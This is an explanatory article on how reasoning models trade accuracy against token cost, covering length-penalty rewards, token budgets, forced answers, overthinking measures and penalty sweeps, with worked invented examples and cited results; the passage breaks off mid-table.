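# Measuring the trade-off between accuracy and token cost in reasoning models

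## What is traded when a reasoning model uses more tokens?

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out its intermediate working, called a chain of thought, before it gives its final answer. Longer chains of thought often make the answer more accurate, particularly on hard problems in mathematics and programming, but they cost more to produce. Many developers therefore reward reasoning models during training for both correct answers and brevity, and they have to decide how much weight to give each. Judging that weighting requires measuring accuracy and length together.

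### Tokens and chains of thought

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. OpenAI estimates that 1,000 tokens of English make about 750 words. The model generates its response one token at a time. It uses the question and the text so far to compute a probability for each possible next token. The software then picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the step until it picks a token that marks the end. The chain of thought consists of the tokens the model generates before its final answer. Raschka (2026), in *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs*, cautions that "reasoning" refers to this intermediate text and does not imply any likeness to human thought.

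A model generates tokens one after another, so each one adds to the response time. For every token, the hardware must also load the model's weights, the numbers fixed by training, as the survey *LLM Inference Unveiled* (2024) explains. Part of the computation grows with the square of the response's length, according to Arora and Zanette's *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently* (2025). Users also pay for the extra tokens. According to OpenAI's guide to reasoning models, the chain of thought can run from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens, which the company hides from the user but bills as output. An example on its developer forum, in *How are reasoning tokens, cached tokens, input tokens, and output tokens counted*, has 3,000 reasoning tokens and a 300-token answer. At $40 per million output tokens, the price OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* gives for the larger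 model, that response costs about 13 cents, of which about one cent is for the visible answer.

### Training with checkable answers

Long chains of thought are largely a product of reinforcement learning, in which a model produces responses, a program scores them, and training updates the model's weights to make higher-scoring responses more probable. This method works best where a program can check the answer. For example, a symbolic calculator can verify a mathematical result, and a set of tests can verify code. The reward can then be 1 for a correct response and 0 for an incorrect one.

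Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe a widely copied version of the procedure in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. For each training question, they sampled 16 responses from the current policy, which is the model with its weights at that point in training. They scored each response, subtracted the group's average score and divided by the group's standard deviation to get the response's "advantage". Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If 4 of the 16 responses are correct and score 1, and the rest score 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct response then has an advantage of about 1.73 and each incorrect one about −0.58. If all 16 are correct or all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

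Their reward scored correctness and format, but not length. During training, responses grew to hundreds and then thousands of tokens, and accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. But Guo and colleagues observed excessive reasoning on simple questions in DeepSeek-R1, the finished model. Longer reasoning can even do harm because errors can accumulate over a long chain, according to *Efficient Reasoning Models*, a survey by Feng, Fang and colleagues (2025). The survey lists length penalties among the widely used remedies.

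### Putting length into the reward

In its simplest form, a length penalty enters the reward like this:

R = C − w × L / M

Here C is 1 for a correct response and 0 for an incorrect one, L is the response's length in tokens, M is the maximum length in training, and w is the penalty weight. *OrderGrad* (2026), a paper on training methods, uses this formula as its baseline, with w = 0.2 and M = 3,072. With these values, a correct response of 1,536 tokens earns 0.9, and one of 3,072 tokens earns 0.8.

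Averaged over many questions, R equals the policy's accuracy minus w times its realised length (the average number of tokens it generates) divided by M. The penalty weight w therefore sets how much accuracy must rise to offset a given number of extra tokens. With the *OrderGrad* numbers, every 1,000 tokens lower the reward by 0.065, so a policy that writes 1,000 more tokens per question gets a higher average reward only if its accuracy rises by more than 6.5 percentage points.

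The penalty also gives the shorter responses in a sampled group positive advantages when all 16 are correct, which is what the developer wants. But it does the same when all 16 are wrong, so training makes short wrong answers more probable. This may be part of the reason *OrderGrad* reports poor performance and a collapse in output for its baseline.

The formula above is a weighted sum, the most common way of combining two aims. *Train Long, Think Short* (2025) also adds up separately weighted rewards, in its case for correctness, length and format. Its length reward is highest near a target length, so extremely short responses receive less of it, as long ones do. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) builds on the same idea, but changes the sign of the length term depending on the question, so that the reward rises with length only where longer responses do better and falls with length where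 shorter ones do.

A strict order of priority sets no exchange rate between correctness and length. Length matters only between responses that are equally correct, just as the second letter matters in a dictionary only when the first letters are the same. Mathematicians call this kind of order lexicographic. *EvoIdeator* (2026), a paper on training models to propose scientific ideas, describes the principle as a hierarchy in which primary objectives come before secondary ones. *From Absolute to Relative* (2026) applies it to length by ranking every correct response above every incorrect one, then sorting the correct ones from short to long in bins wide enough that trivial differences in length do not count.

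A developer can also reward brevity only when the answer is correct. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) call this a conditioned length reward in *GDPO*. In their version, a correct response earns 1, plus a further reward if it is no longer than 4,000 tokens. Arora and Zanette apply the same condition to a penalty. A wrong response earns 0, and a correct one earns 1 minus a penalty based on its length relative to other correct responses to the same question. With a penalty weight of 0.2, a correct response of average length earns 0.90, and one that is a standard deviation longer earns 0.85. ThinkPrune, a method that Feng and colleagues describe, is harsher and gives no reward for a correct answer that exceeds the length limit.

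Four invented responses to one question show how the schemes differ. The weighted sums use M = 8,000, and the conditioned reward adds 0.4 for a correct response of at most 4,000 tokens.

| Response | Weighted sum, w = 0.4 | Weighted sum, w = 1.6 | Strict order | Conditioned reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 1,000 tokens | 0.95 | 0.80 | 1st | 1.4 |
| Correct, 6,000 tokens | 0.70 | −0.20 | 2nd | 1.0 |
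| Wrong, 500 tokens | −0.03 | −0.10 | tied last | 0 |
| Wrong, 6,000 tokens | −0.30 | −1.20 | tied last | 0 |

At the higher penalty weight, the weighted sum ranks a quick wrong answer above a slow correct one. The strict order and the conditioned reward prevent this, but only when comparing single responses. Across a set of questions, training on the conditioned reward can still sacrifice accuracy for shorter responses. Suppose one policy answers 80% of questions correctly, half of those within the limit, and another answers 75% correctly, all of those within the limit. If brevity and correctness each earn a reward of 1, the more accurate policy averages 0.80 + 0.40 = 1.20 and the less accurate one 0.75 + 0.75 = 1.50. The more accurate policy scores higher only if the brevity reward is below about 0.14. Reducing the weight may not have the intended effect in an actual training run, since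 Liu and colleagues found that this did not reliably shift a model's priorities.

### Operating points and the Pareto frontier

Once training is over, an evaluator runs the policy on a set of test questions and records its accuracy and its realised length. That pair of numbers is an operating point. Take four of them:

| Policy | Accuracy | Realised length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| P | 70% | 2,000 |
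| Q | 78% | 4,000 |
| R | 76% | 5,000 |
| S | 80% | 9,000 |

One operating point dominates another if it is at least as good on both accuracy and length and better on at least one. Q dominates R because it is more accurate and shorter, so nobody who cares only about these two quantities has a reason to choose R. This is the only pair in which one point dominates the other. P, Q and S make up the Pareto frontier, the set of operating points that no other measured point dominates. The frontier depends on which points have been measured, so adding a fifth policy with 79% accuracy at 3,500 tokens would remove Q from it even if Q itself stayed the same.

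Choosing among P, Q and S requires deciding how many tokens a point of accuracy is worth. Moving from P to Q gains 8 percentage points for 2,000 more tokens, or 4 points per 1,000. Moving from Q to S gains 2 points for 5,000 more tokens, or 0.4 per 1,000. A user who values 1,000 tokens as much as one point of accuracy should pick Q. Someone running a service that loses customers with every second of delay may prefer P, and a mathematician with one hard problem will probably choose S.

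### Varying the budget and varying the training

Two kinds of experiment produce similar-looking plots of accuracy against tokens. One varies the number of tokens given to a single policy. The other compares policies trained with different penalty weights.

The simplest way to vary the tokens of a fixed policy is to set a token budget, the most tokens it may generate on a question. Responses can be far shorter than the budget. *ReasonLab* (2026), a study of multiple-choice question answering, found that at a medium setting its models averaged between 590 and 1,611 reasoning tokens per question, or 7% to 20% of the budget. Raising a budget that the model rarely approaches will change little. A low budget can cut off a response before any answer appears, and OpenAI warns its customers that they still pay for those tokens. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) tested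 six models with budgets from about 1,000 to 32,000 tokens. With an effectively unlimited budget, the models had averaged between 4,844 and 18,099 tokens, and those with more concise chains of thought tended to lose less accuracy as the budget was reduced.

Many commercial models also have an effort setting, which influences how much the model writes but doesn't guarantee a particular length. OpenAI's settings range from "none" to "max", and the available options vary by model. Changing the setting is still a way of running the same model differently.

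Changing the penalty weight in training produces a different policy, which writes different text even with the same token budget. Arora and Zanette showed the effects of changing the weight and changing the budget on one plot. They trained each of two small reasoning models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, with penalty weights of 0, 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4. They also plotted the original models with cutoffs between 8,000 and 32,000 tokens, counting every unfinished response as wrong. The cutoff results show how a tighter limit would affect an existing model, while the penalty-weight results are useful for deciding how to train one. For example, one 7-billion-parameter policy used about 30% fewer tokens on a mathematics test and scored one percentage point lower.

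Each penalty weight produces a policy with its own curve of accuracy against token budget, so testing five weights at five budgets gives 25 results on each benchmark. Arora and Zanette tested their trained policies only at a limit of 32,000 tokens, so their results don't show how the five policies would rank at a limit of 2,000.

### How each weighting can be made to look better

Suppose a developer trains one policy with a light length penalty and another with a heavy one, then tests each policy on easy and hard questions at two token budgets. The accuracies below are invented.

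| Questions and budget | Light penalty | Heavy penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Easy, 2,000 tokens | 70% | 88% |
| Easy, 16,000 tokens | 91% | 90% |
| Hard, 2,000 tokens | 8% | 20% |
| Hard, 16,000 tokens | 50% | 35% |

Advocates of the heavy penalty can accurately report an 18-point lead from the first row, and advocates of the light penalty a 15-point lead from the last, but neither result shows which weighting is better. The comparison is even less informative if each policy appears only at the budget and on the questions that suit it, because the difference between the two numbers then mixes the effect of the weighting with the effects of budget and difficulty.

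Rankings of real models cross in this way. In *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them*, de Souza and Panisson (2026) tested four models at seven budgets from 64 to 4,096 tokens. On a set of grade-school mathematics problems, LLaMA-3.3 70B led GPT-OSS 20B by 62.4% to 48.6% at 256 tokens. At 4,096 tokens, GPT-OSS 20B was first with 94.9%, and LLaMA-3.3 70B had dropped out of the top two. The best model also changed with the budget on the other two benchmarks, although some leads were too small to be statistically significant. Because these were four separate models, the experiment does not isolate the effect of a reward weighting. But a length penalty changes how much a policy writes, and curves are likely to cross when policies write different amounts.

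Some product launches also use mismatched comparisons. When OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, it reported that the model scored 5.5 points higher than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on a test of professional work, at about 5% of the estimated cost per task. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that Astra ran at its "xhigh" effort setting on all 122 tasks. Fable ran at its maximum setting, and its score covered only 113 tasks because the leaderboard excluded nine that involved a fallback model. Those nine tasks are about 7% of the test, so excluding them could move the average by a few points. At a lower effort setting, Fable would probably have cost less and might have scored differently. Astra may well be the better value, but the reported differences in score and cost apply only to these settings and sets of tasks.

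## How does accuracy change as the token budget grows?

Accuracy usually rises steeply at first and then levels off, and in some experiments it eventually falls. Whether a fall can appear depends on how the evaluator draws the curve. The four common methods are to count only the responses that finish within the budget, to cut off the reasoning and force an answer, to ask the model to think for longer or shorter, and to sample many answers from successive points in a single chain of thought. These methods can produce very different curves for the same model.

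The table illustrates the differences with five invented responses, each to a different question. For each budget, it shows the answer the model gives if its reasoning stops there, and marks the responses that have finished by then.

| Response | Full length | 1,000 tokens | 2,000 tokens | 4,000 tokens | 8,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 800 | right (finished) | right (finished) | right (finished) | right (finished) |
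| B | 1,500 | right | right (finished) | right (finished) | right (finished) |
| C | 3,000 | right | right | wrong (finished) | wrong (finished) |
| D | 6,000 | wrong | wrong | right | right (finished) |
| E | 7,000 | wrong | right | right | wrong (finished) |

### Counting only finished responses

The strictest method counts a response as correct only if the model finished it within t tokens. Aggarwal, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *OptimalThinkingBench*, call the result overthinking-adjusted accuracy:

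OAA_t = (1/n) × Σ Correct_i × I(ThinkTokens_i < t)

Here n is the number of questions, Correct_i is 1 if the response to question i is right and 0 if it is wrong, and I is 1 if the response used fewer than t thinking tokens and 0 otherwise. For the five responses, OAA is 20% at 1,000 tokens, when only A has finished, and 40% at 2,000. It is still 40% at 4,000 because C finishes with a wrong answer. It reaches 60% at 8,000.

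This curve can never fall, because raising t can add correct responses but cannot remove any. A correct response adds 1/n once t passes its length, and a wrong one adds nothing at any t. The curve therefore cannot show that the model had the right answers to C and E and then abandoned them.

The guarantee holds when the evaluator applies every threshold to the same stored responses. Aggarwal and colleagues did this for thresholds up to 1,000 tokens and summarised the curve by the area under it. De Souza and Panisson instead ran their models separately at each budget and scored cut-off responses as wrong. A model can give a different response on each run, so a curve drawn this way may dip by chance.

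Leaving out unfinished responses, instead of scoring them as wrong, produces a misleading curve. Among the invented responses that have finished, accuracy is 100% at 1,000 and 2,000 tokens, 67% at 4,000 and 60% at 8,000. Most of this decline occurs because the model tends to finish easy questions first, so larger budgets add harder questions to the sample. *The Coupling Tax* (2026) reports that a model limited to 512 tokens on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, was right on 99.0% of the responses it finished and 31.8% of those it did not, even though software tried to recover answers from the unfinished text.

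Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) found a similar effect in the *s1* paper. They repeatedly sampled responses from their model, s1-32B, until one fit under a length limit. Accuracy on the AIME fell as they raised the limit from 3,500 to 16,000 tokens. At the tightest limit, they needed an average of 655 attempts per response. They suspect that in most short responses the model was on the right track from the start, while long ones contain mistakes and backtracking.

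### Forcing an answer

Muennighoff and colleagues also introduced budget forcing. When the reasoning reaches the limit, software inserts the marker that ends it, sometimes followed by "Final Answer:", and the model has to answer from what it has written so far. Responses that finish before the limit are unchanged.

For the five invented responses, this gives 60% accuracy at 1,000 tokens, 80% at 2,000 and 4,000, and 60% at 8,000. The curve falls at the end because the model replaces its right answer to E with a wrong one. It starts much higher than the finished-only curve because B and C already have right answers at 1,000 tokens. At 8,000 tokens every response has finished, so the two curves meet.

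*Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?* (Carlon, Ginis and Algaba, 2026) measured both curves for one model, Qwen3-14B. The model generated eight responses to each of 500 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options per question.

| Token budget | Finished | Finished and correct | Correct when forced to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 20.3% | 18.2% | 59.7% |
| 2,048 | 72.1% | 58.0% | 72.1% |

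At 512 tokens, the choice of method changes measured accuracy by more than 40 percentage points, and each figure is valid for a different use. A user who needs a finished response within 512 tokens will get a correct one 18.2% of the time. If the user's software can interrupt the model and ask for an answer, that rises to 59.7%. Carlon and colleagues obtained these forced answers by comparing the probabilities the model assigned to the answer letters. When they had the model write out an answer instead, the results were similar, at 59.1% and 70.9%.

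Much of the forced accuracy at small budgets comes from questions the model can answer without reasoning. In a separate set of runs, Qwen3-14B scored 50.4% on these questions with no thinking tokens and 76.8% with full thinking. The unfinished reasoning still matters. When Carlon and colleagues replaced it with equally long reasoning about a different question, accuracy fell by 17.8 points on average.

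Forcing an answer also helps separate a model's ability to solve a problem from its ability to finish a response. *ThinkBit* (2026) tested compressed copies of the small model Qwen3-1.7B on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. With up to 32,000 tokens and no forcing, one copy scored 39.0% and another scored 27.8%. With answers forced at 16,000 tokens, they scored 41.0% and 41.4%. The first copy had led because it finished more often. Comparisons of penalty weights could be skewed in the same way, because a heavier length penalty trains a policy to finish sooner. On a finished-only curve, that policy can look better at small budgets even if its reasoning is no closer to a solution.

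*ThinkBit* also reports clear drops in accuracy. One compressed copy's forced accuracy fell from 36.6% at 4,000 tokens to 28.8% at 16,000, while the uncompressed model's rose from 82.4% to 90.0%. In Carlon and colleagues' tests of five models, late drops were at most about one percentage point, well within the margin of error.

Forced-answer curves depend on details that evaluators do not always report, including which model gives the answer and how the reasoning model was trained. *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* (2026) passed the same unfinished reasoning to different answering models. One, Jev, did significantly better than ordinary forced answering in 21 of 35 comparisons and significantly worse in none. Raschka reports that NVIDIA trained Nemotron 3 Ultra on chains of thought cut at random points and followed by the original final answer, which prepares the model for interruption.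 Qwen3 can also answer when interrupted, although its developers did not explicitly train it to do so.

An evaluator can use one run to measure accuracy at many token budgets. *Self-Improving Long-Horizon Reasoning by Learning Summaries from Local Continuations* (2026) describes pausing each run every 8,192 tokens, up to about 128,000, forcing an answer from a copy of the text, and then letting the original continue.

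Budget forcing can also lengthen a response. When the model generates an end marker, the software replaces it with the word "Wait", and the model continues. This raised s1-32B's score on the 2024 AIME from 50.0% to 56.7%, or from 15 to 17 of the 30 problems. The gains flattened out after six extensions, and too many could send the model into repetitive loops. Accuracy also depends on the added word. On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, two extensions with "Wait" raised accuracy from 57.6% to 59.6%, while two with no added word lowered it to 55.1%.

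An exact token budget lengthens short responses, whereas a cap leaves them unchanged. *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) tests exact budgets by adding "Wait" until the reasoning reaches the required length. Invented response A, for example, was already correct at 800 tokens. Under an exact budget of 4,000 tokens, the model would have to generate 3,200 more and could change its answer while doing so.

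### Requesting a budget or an effort level

The evaluator can also let the model stop on its own but ask it to use fewer or more tokens. This produces new responses at each setting, so the five invented responses give a single operating point, with 60% accuracy and a realised length of 3,660 tokens. Suppose they came from a high effort setting, and that the same model averages 500 tokens and 40% accuracy at low effort, and 1,600 tokens and 80% at medium effort. This curve also falls at the end, because at high effort the model reconsiders some answers it would have left alone at medium effort.

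Stating a token budget in the prompt often has little effect on response length. Carlon and colleagues told Qwen3-14B that it had at most 512, 2,048, 8,192 or 16,384 tokens for its reasoning, but did not enforce the limit during generation. On GPQA Diamond, the median length was 3,741 tokens with the smallest stated budget, 3,925 with the largest and 4,487 with none. The prompt also asked the model to adapt its strategy and answer once it had enough evidence, and it made responses somewhat shorter whatever number it contained. Only 1.9% of them stayed within 512 tokens. Plotting accuracy against the stated budget would therefore spread responses of nearly the same length across a 32-fold range, so the horizontal axis should show actual length.

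Muennighoff and colleagues had similar trouble with s1-32B, which could not reliably count tokens. When they limited the number of reasoning steps instead, the model wrote fewer but longer steps. When they put token limits in the prompt, accuracy on the AIME tended to be lower in runs that used more tokens, though there were only five runs on 30 problems.

Effort settings work better because developers train models to follow them. Raschka describes several recipes based on length penalties. Thinking Machines Lab put an effort value between 0 and 1 in the instructions for its Inkling model and penalized each token more heavily when the value was low. DeepSeek trained separate versions of V4 with different length penalties and then combined them in one model. For Kimi K3, Moonshot used a harsher rule on simple checkable tasks, giving any response over the token budget a reward of −1 even if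 it was correct. It trained low-, high- and max-effort versions with different budgets before combining them. These models have in effect learned several penalty weights at once, and the user chooses among them.

Lowering a model's effort setting gives different results from cutting off its high-effort reasoning. Carlon and colleagues compared the two in OpenAI's gpt-oss models, which have low, medium and high settings. For each question, they cut the high-effort reasoning to the length of the lower-effort reasoning and compared the resulting answers. The lower-effort answers were 14.5 to 26.3 percentage points more accurate on GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro. On 490 open-ended mathematics problems, the larger model scored 61.2% at low effort, compared with 19.2% for high-effort reasoning cut to the same length.

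Most of this advantage seems to come from finishing before the cutoff. When Carlon and colleagues stopped both settings at 512 tokens and compared only pairs in which neither had finished, the differences in accuracy were small and went in both directions. High effort could also be more accurate when the model had enough tokens to finish reasoning. A forced-answer curve drawn from high-effort responses can therefore greatly understate how accurate the same policy can be with few tokens.

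### Resampling answers from one chain of thought

A forced answer is a single sample, and the model might answer differently if asked again. An evaluator can estimate the chance of a correct answer at a given point by keeping the reasoning up to that point fixed and sampling several answers. Repeating this at other points in the same chain of thought shows how this chance changes as the reasoning proceeds.

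Suppose the evaluator samples four answers at each point in the five invented chains. The table gives the number of correct ones.

| Chain | 1,000 tokens | 2,000 tokens | 4,000 tokens | 8,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| B | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| C | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| D | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| E | 1 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Share correct | 55% | 80% | 70% | 65% |

If every chain stops at the same point, the best choice is 2,000 tokens, which gives 80% accuracy. But the chains peak at different points, and stopping each one at its own peak would give 19 correct answers out of 20, or 95%. The loss from continued thinking therefore looks larger when measured from the individual peaks than from the peak of the average curve. Here it averages 30 points from the individual peaks and is 15 points from the average curve's peak.

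### Gains per token and changed answers

Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *When More Thinking Hurts*, drew a detailed forced-answer curve, with 32 budgets from 500 to 16,000 tokens. They tested s1-32B and a version of DeepSeek-R1 with 32 billion parameters, R1-32B, on 60 AIME problems from 2024 and 2025. They ended the reasoning when it reached the budget and added "Wait" if the model tried to stop early, so the budget was close to the number of tokens the model used. Their measure of the marginal gain is the change in accuracy from each additional 500 tokens:

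MU(t) = Acc(t + 500) − Acc(t)

The table shows the accuracies they report. The gains, calculated from those accuracies, are in percentage points per 1,000 tokens since the previous row.

| Budget | R1-32B accuracy | Gain per 1,000 tokens | s1-32B accuracy | Gain per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 28.2% | – | 24.8% | – |
| 2,000 | 37.8% | 6.4 | 33.2% | 5.6 |
| 4,000 | 46.5% | 4.4 | 41.8% | 4.3 |
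| 6,000 | 50.2% | 1.9 | 44.5% | 1.4 |
| 8,000 | 53.8% | 1.8 | 47.1% | 1.3 |
| 12,000 | 55.8% | 0.5 | 47.6% | 0.1 |
| 16,000 | 54.9% | −0.2 | 45.8% | −0.5 |

Of these budgets, 8,000 tokens would be the best choice for a user who values 1,000 tokens as much as one percentage point of accuracy. Beyond 8,000 tokens, each model gains at most half a point per additional 1,000 tokens.

Zhou and colleagues also tracked how often answers changed from wrong to right or from right to wrong as the budget grew. They report that right-to-wrong changes outnumbered wrong-to-right ones once the budget reached about 7,000 tokens for R1-32B and about 5,000 for s1-32B. They read 80 of the right-to-wrong cases and judged that in 54 the model had explicitly reconsidered a correct answer and rejected it, and that in 10 others the text had become repetitive or unfocused.

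These counts are hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper. From 1,000 tokens onwards, Zhou and colleagues count 142 helpful changes and 31 harmful ones, a net gain of 111 correct answers on only 60 problems. R1-32B's fall from 55.8% to 54.9% is about half a problem, which is impossible if the model gave one answer to each problem, as the paper describes. The diminishing gains are more believable because they are large and appear in both models. The exact point where thinking becomes harmful needs better evidence.

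It is also unclear how much of the late decline comes from adding "Wait". Zhou and colleagues checked chains that grew long without an added "Wait" and found similarly low accuracy. But models tend to write long chains on hard problems, so those chains would have low accuracy even if the extra thinking did not reduce it.

### Measuring overthinking within a chain

Guan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking*, applied resampling on a much larger scale. Their procedure, step-wise truncation probing, works as follows:

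1. The model writes a complete chain of thought.
2. Software divides the chain into steps at blank lines, merging short blocks until the steps average about 256 tokens.
3. At the end of each step, the software closes the reasoning and samples 16 answers. It also samples 16 answers with no reasoning at all.
4. The share of correct answers after step k is P(k), and the number of thinking tokens up to that point is L(k).

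Let n be the last step and k* the earliest point at which P(k) reaches its highest measured value. Guan and colleagues define the overthinking ratio (OR) and accuracy degradation (AD) as:

OR = 1 − L(k*) / L(n)

AD = P(k*) − P(n)

Accuracy for chain C, an invented example, peaks at 2,000 of its 3,000 tokens, so its OR is 33%. Its AD is 75 points because correct answers then fall from four out of four to one out of four. Chain D's accuracy peaks at the end, so both measures are zero.

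The experiment tested six models with between 4 and 32 billion parameters, including GPT-OSS-20B and several versions of Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1. The 963 questions came from four benchmark groups: the AIME, MATH-500, GPQA Diamond and LiveCodeBench, which tests programming. Each model wrote 16 chains of up to 32,768 thinking tokens for each question, making 92,448 chains in total. At 256 tokens per step, this means sampling roughly 37 million answers.

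On average, 64.3% of a chain's thinking tokens came after its measured accuracy peak, and accuracy was 9.03 percentage points lower at the end than at the peak. The average share of tokens after the peak ranged from 41.1% for GPT-OSS-20B to 74.4% for the larger of two Qwen3 models, and the average drop in accuracy ranged from 5.64 to 13.40 points. Two chains from the same model for the same question differed by an average of 20 points in the share of tokens after the peak and 10 points in the accuracy drop, so even a well-chosen token limit for a question would suit some chains better than others.

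OR can be high even when thinking longer did no harm. If accuracy peaks early and stays there, OR is high but AD is zero. The extra tokens were unnecessary in hindsight, though the model may have needed some of them to check its answer. If the model never produces a right answer from a chain, that chain's OR is 100%, because its earliest "peak" is at zero tokens. Most of the later steps in the experiment left measured accuracy unchanged.

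### How much of the peak is chance?

Both measures depend on picking the highest of many noisy readings, which overstates the peak. Suppose the model's true chance of answering correctly is 70% at each of 30 points along a chain, so that thinking longer neither helps nor hurts. With 16 answers at each point, the highest of the 30 readings will average 91%, while the final reading will average 70%. AD would therefore be about 21 points even though true accuracy never changed. OR would be about 60%, because the first reading to reach the maximum comes, on average, about two-fifths of the way through the chain.

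Thirty points is realistic, since full thinking in the experiment averaged 8,281 tokens, or about 32 steps. But a true rate of 70% is close to a worst case, because readings vary much less when the model is almost certain to be right or wrong. The average AD of 9.03 is well below 21, and we cannot tell from the calculation alone how much of that 9.03 is due to chance.

Guan and colleagues address part of the problem in their appendices. They recalculated both measures using random subsets of the 16 answers at each point:

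| Answers per point | Average OR | Average AD (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 74.7% | 11.07 |
| 8 | 69.1% | 9.87 |
| 12 | 66.2% | 9.34 |
| 16 | 64.3% | 9.03 |

Both measures shrink as the number of answers grows, as expected if noise inflates them, and neither has levelled off by 16 answers. The true values are therefore probably lower than the headline figures. The paper also cautions that 16 answers may not be enough to find the true peak.

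The table does not show how much lower the true values are. If the model's true chance of being right is 95% at every point on a chain, at least one of 30 points will almost certainly have a perfect score, whether the evaluator samples 4 answers per point or 16. AD would be about 5 percentage points in both cases, entirely by chance. AD can therefore stay fairly stable as the sample grows and still contain a lot of noise.

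Guan and colleagues calculated a 95% confidence interval for AD of 8.36 to 9.72 points by repeatedly resampling the questions and chains while keeping the 16 recorded answers at each point fixed. The interval therefore covers uncertainty about which questions and chains they used, but not the inflation from choosing the highest reading.

A better test would find the peak using 8 of the 16 answers and measure accuracy there using the other 8. For the chain with a constant 70% chance, the second set would average 70%, and the apparent loss would disappear. Guan and colleagues do not report such a test, although the recorded answers would allow it.

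Some evidence suggests that part of the decline is real. Guan and colleagues also compared each reading with the one before it, which does not involve choosing a peak. If accuracy were constant, rises and falls would be about equally common, but falls outnumbered rises in some later parts of the chains. This supports the idea that long reasoning sometimes lowers accuracy, though it doesn't confirm a loss of 9 points.

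### Oracle frontiers

Guan and colleagues then used the same measurements to ask how many tokens a system could save by stopping at the right time. For each average budget B, they calculated the highest accuracy that an oracle could achieve. An oracle here is an imaginary decision-maker that already has the measured accuracy at every possible stopping point:

F(B) = the highest average accuracy among all sets of choices that use at most B thinking tokens on average

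The table compares three strategies in which an oracle decides how much thinking to allow. With routing, the oracle chooses between no thinking and full thinking for each question. With fixed caps, it chooses one token limit per question for all 16 chains. With early exit, it chooses a separate stopping point for each chain. The table shows how much of the full-thinking budget each strategy needs to match full thinking's accuracy of 72.3%, and the highest accuracy each can reach.

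| Strategy | Budget needed to match full thinking | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Routing | 71.4% | about 73% |
| Fixed caps | 35.0% | about 76% |
| Early exit | 14.2% | about 81% |

The invented chains show where such savings come from, assuming the model gets every question wrong without thinking. Full thinking uses 18,300 tokens and gives 13 correct answers out of 20. A routing oracle can match that accuracy with fewer tokens only by skipping E, which saves 7,000 tokens and leaves 62% of the original total. An early-exit oracle can also get 13 correct answers, with 26% of the tokens, by stopping A at 800 tokens, B and C at 1,000 and E at 2,000, and skipping D.

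The order of the three strategies follows from their definitions. A cap of zero or a very high cap reproduces either routing choice, and separate stopping points can reproduce any cap, so an oracle with more freedom can never do worse. The experiment measures the size of the gaps, which may be partly due to noise. Early exit has only 16 answers per stopping point and dozens of points to choose from. Its maximum accuracy of about 81% is the 72.3% at the end of the chains plus the AD of 9.03, so any inflation in AD carries over in full. Each cap's accuracy is much more reliable because it is measured from 256 answers, 16 from each of 16 chains. Routing has only two options per question, so it has the fewest chances to pick one whose measured accuracy is high by luck.

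Nobody could use these oracles in practice, because they choose a stopping point after the model has written the whole chain and need the correct answers to know which point was best. A working system has to decide before or while the model writes, without the full chain or the correct answers. The frontiers are upper references for judging working systems.

To make that comparison easier, Guan and colleagues released their measurements as a benchmark, OTBench, with separate questions for training, tuning and testing. They adapted one published method for each strategy: ThinkSwitcher for routing, Predictive Scheduling for caps and ThinkBrake for early exit. All three fell below their frontiers. Better predictions of when to stop may close some of the shortfall, but probably not all of it. On a chain where the true chance of a right answer is always 70%, the early-exit frontier would include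 a lucky measurement of around 91%, which no real method could achieve consistently.

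## What happens to accuracy and length when the length penalty is made stronger?

Up to a point, a stronger length penalty shortens responses with little loss of accuracy, and accuracy sometimes rises. Beyond that point, accuracy falls much more for each token removed. Where that point lies depends on the model, the questions and the training algorithm, so a penalty can look bad because something else in training went wrong.

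### How a penalty sweep works

In a penalty sweep, the developer trains copies of one model with different penalty weights, keeping everything else the same, including the training questions, the number of training steps and the maximum response length. An evaluator then tests all the policies on the same questions with the same token budget and finds the Pareto frontier of their operating points.

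One of the penalty weights should be zero. Training can change response length even without a penalty, so a comparison with the original model would include changes that the penalty did not cause.

### Five weights on three tests

The reward that Arora and Zanette used in their sweep is:

R = C × (1 − w × σ(z)), where z = (L − m) / s

C, L and w have the same meanings as before, and m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the lengths of correct responses to the same question. The sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. With w = 0.4, a correct response earns 0.89 if it is one standard deviation shorter than average and 0.65 if it is two standard deviations longer, and it can never earn less than 0.60.

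The two starting models had learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1. Arora and Zanette trained each policy for only 100 steps, on 3,200 mathematics questions. The table shows accuracy and actual length in tokens for the 7-billion-parameter model.

| Penalty weight | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 92.6%, 1,626 | 93.3%, 4,044 | 55.7%, 13,173 |
| 0 | 93.6%, 1,346 | 92.7%, 3,340 | 53.7%, 11,725 |
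| 0.05 | 92.7%, 943 | 92.3%, 3,259 | 56.0%, 10,768 |
| 0.1 | 91.7%, 813 | 92.1%, 2,824 | 51.3%, 10,893 |
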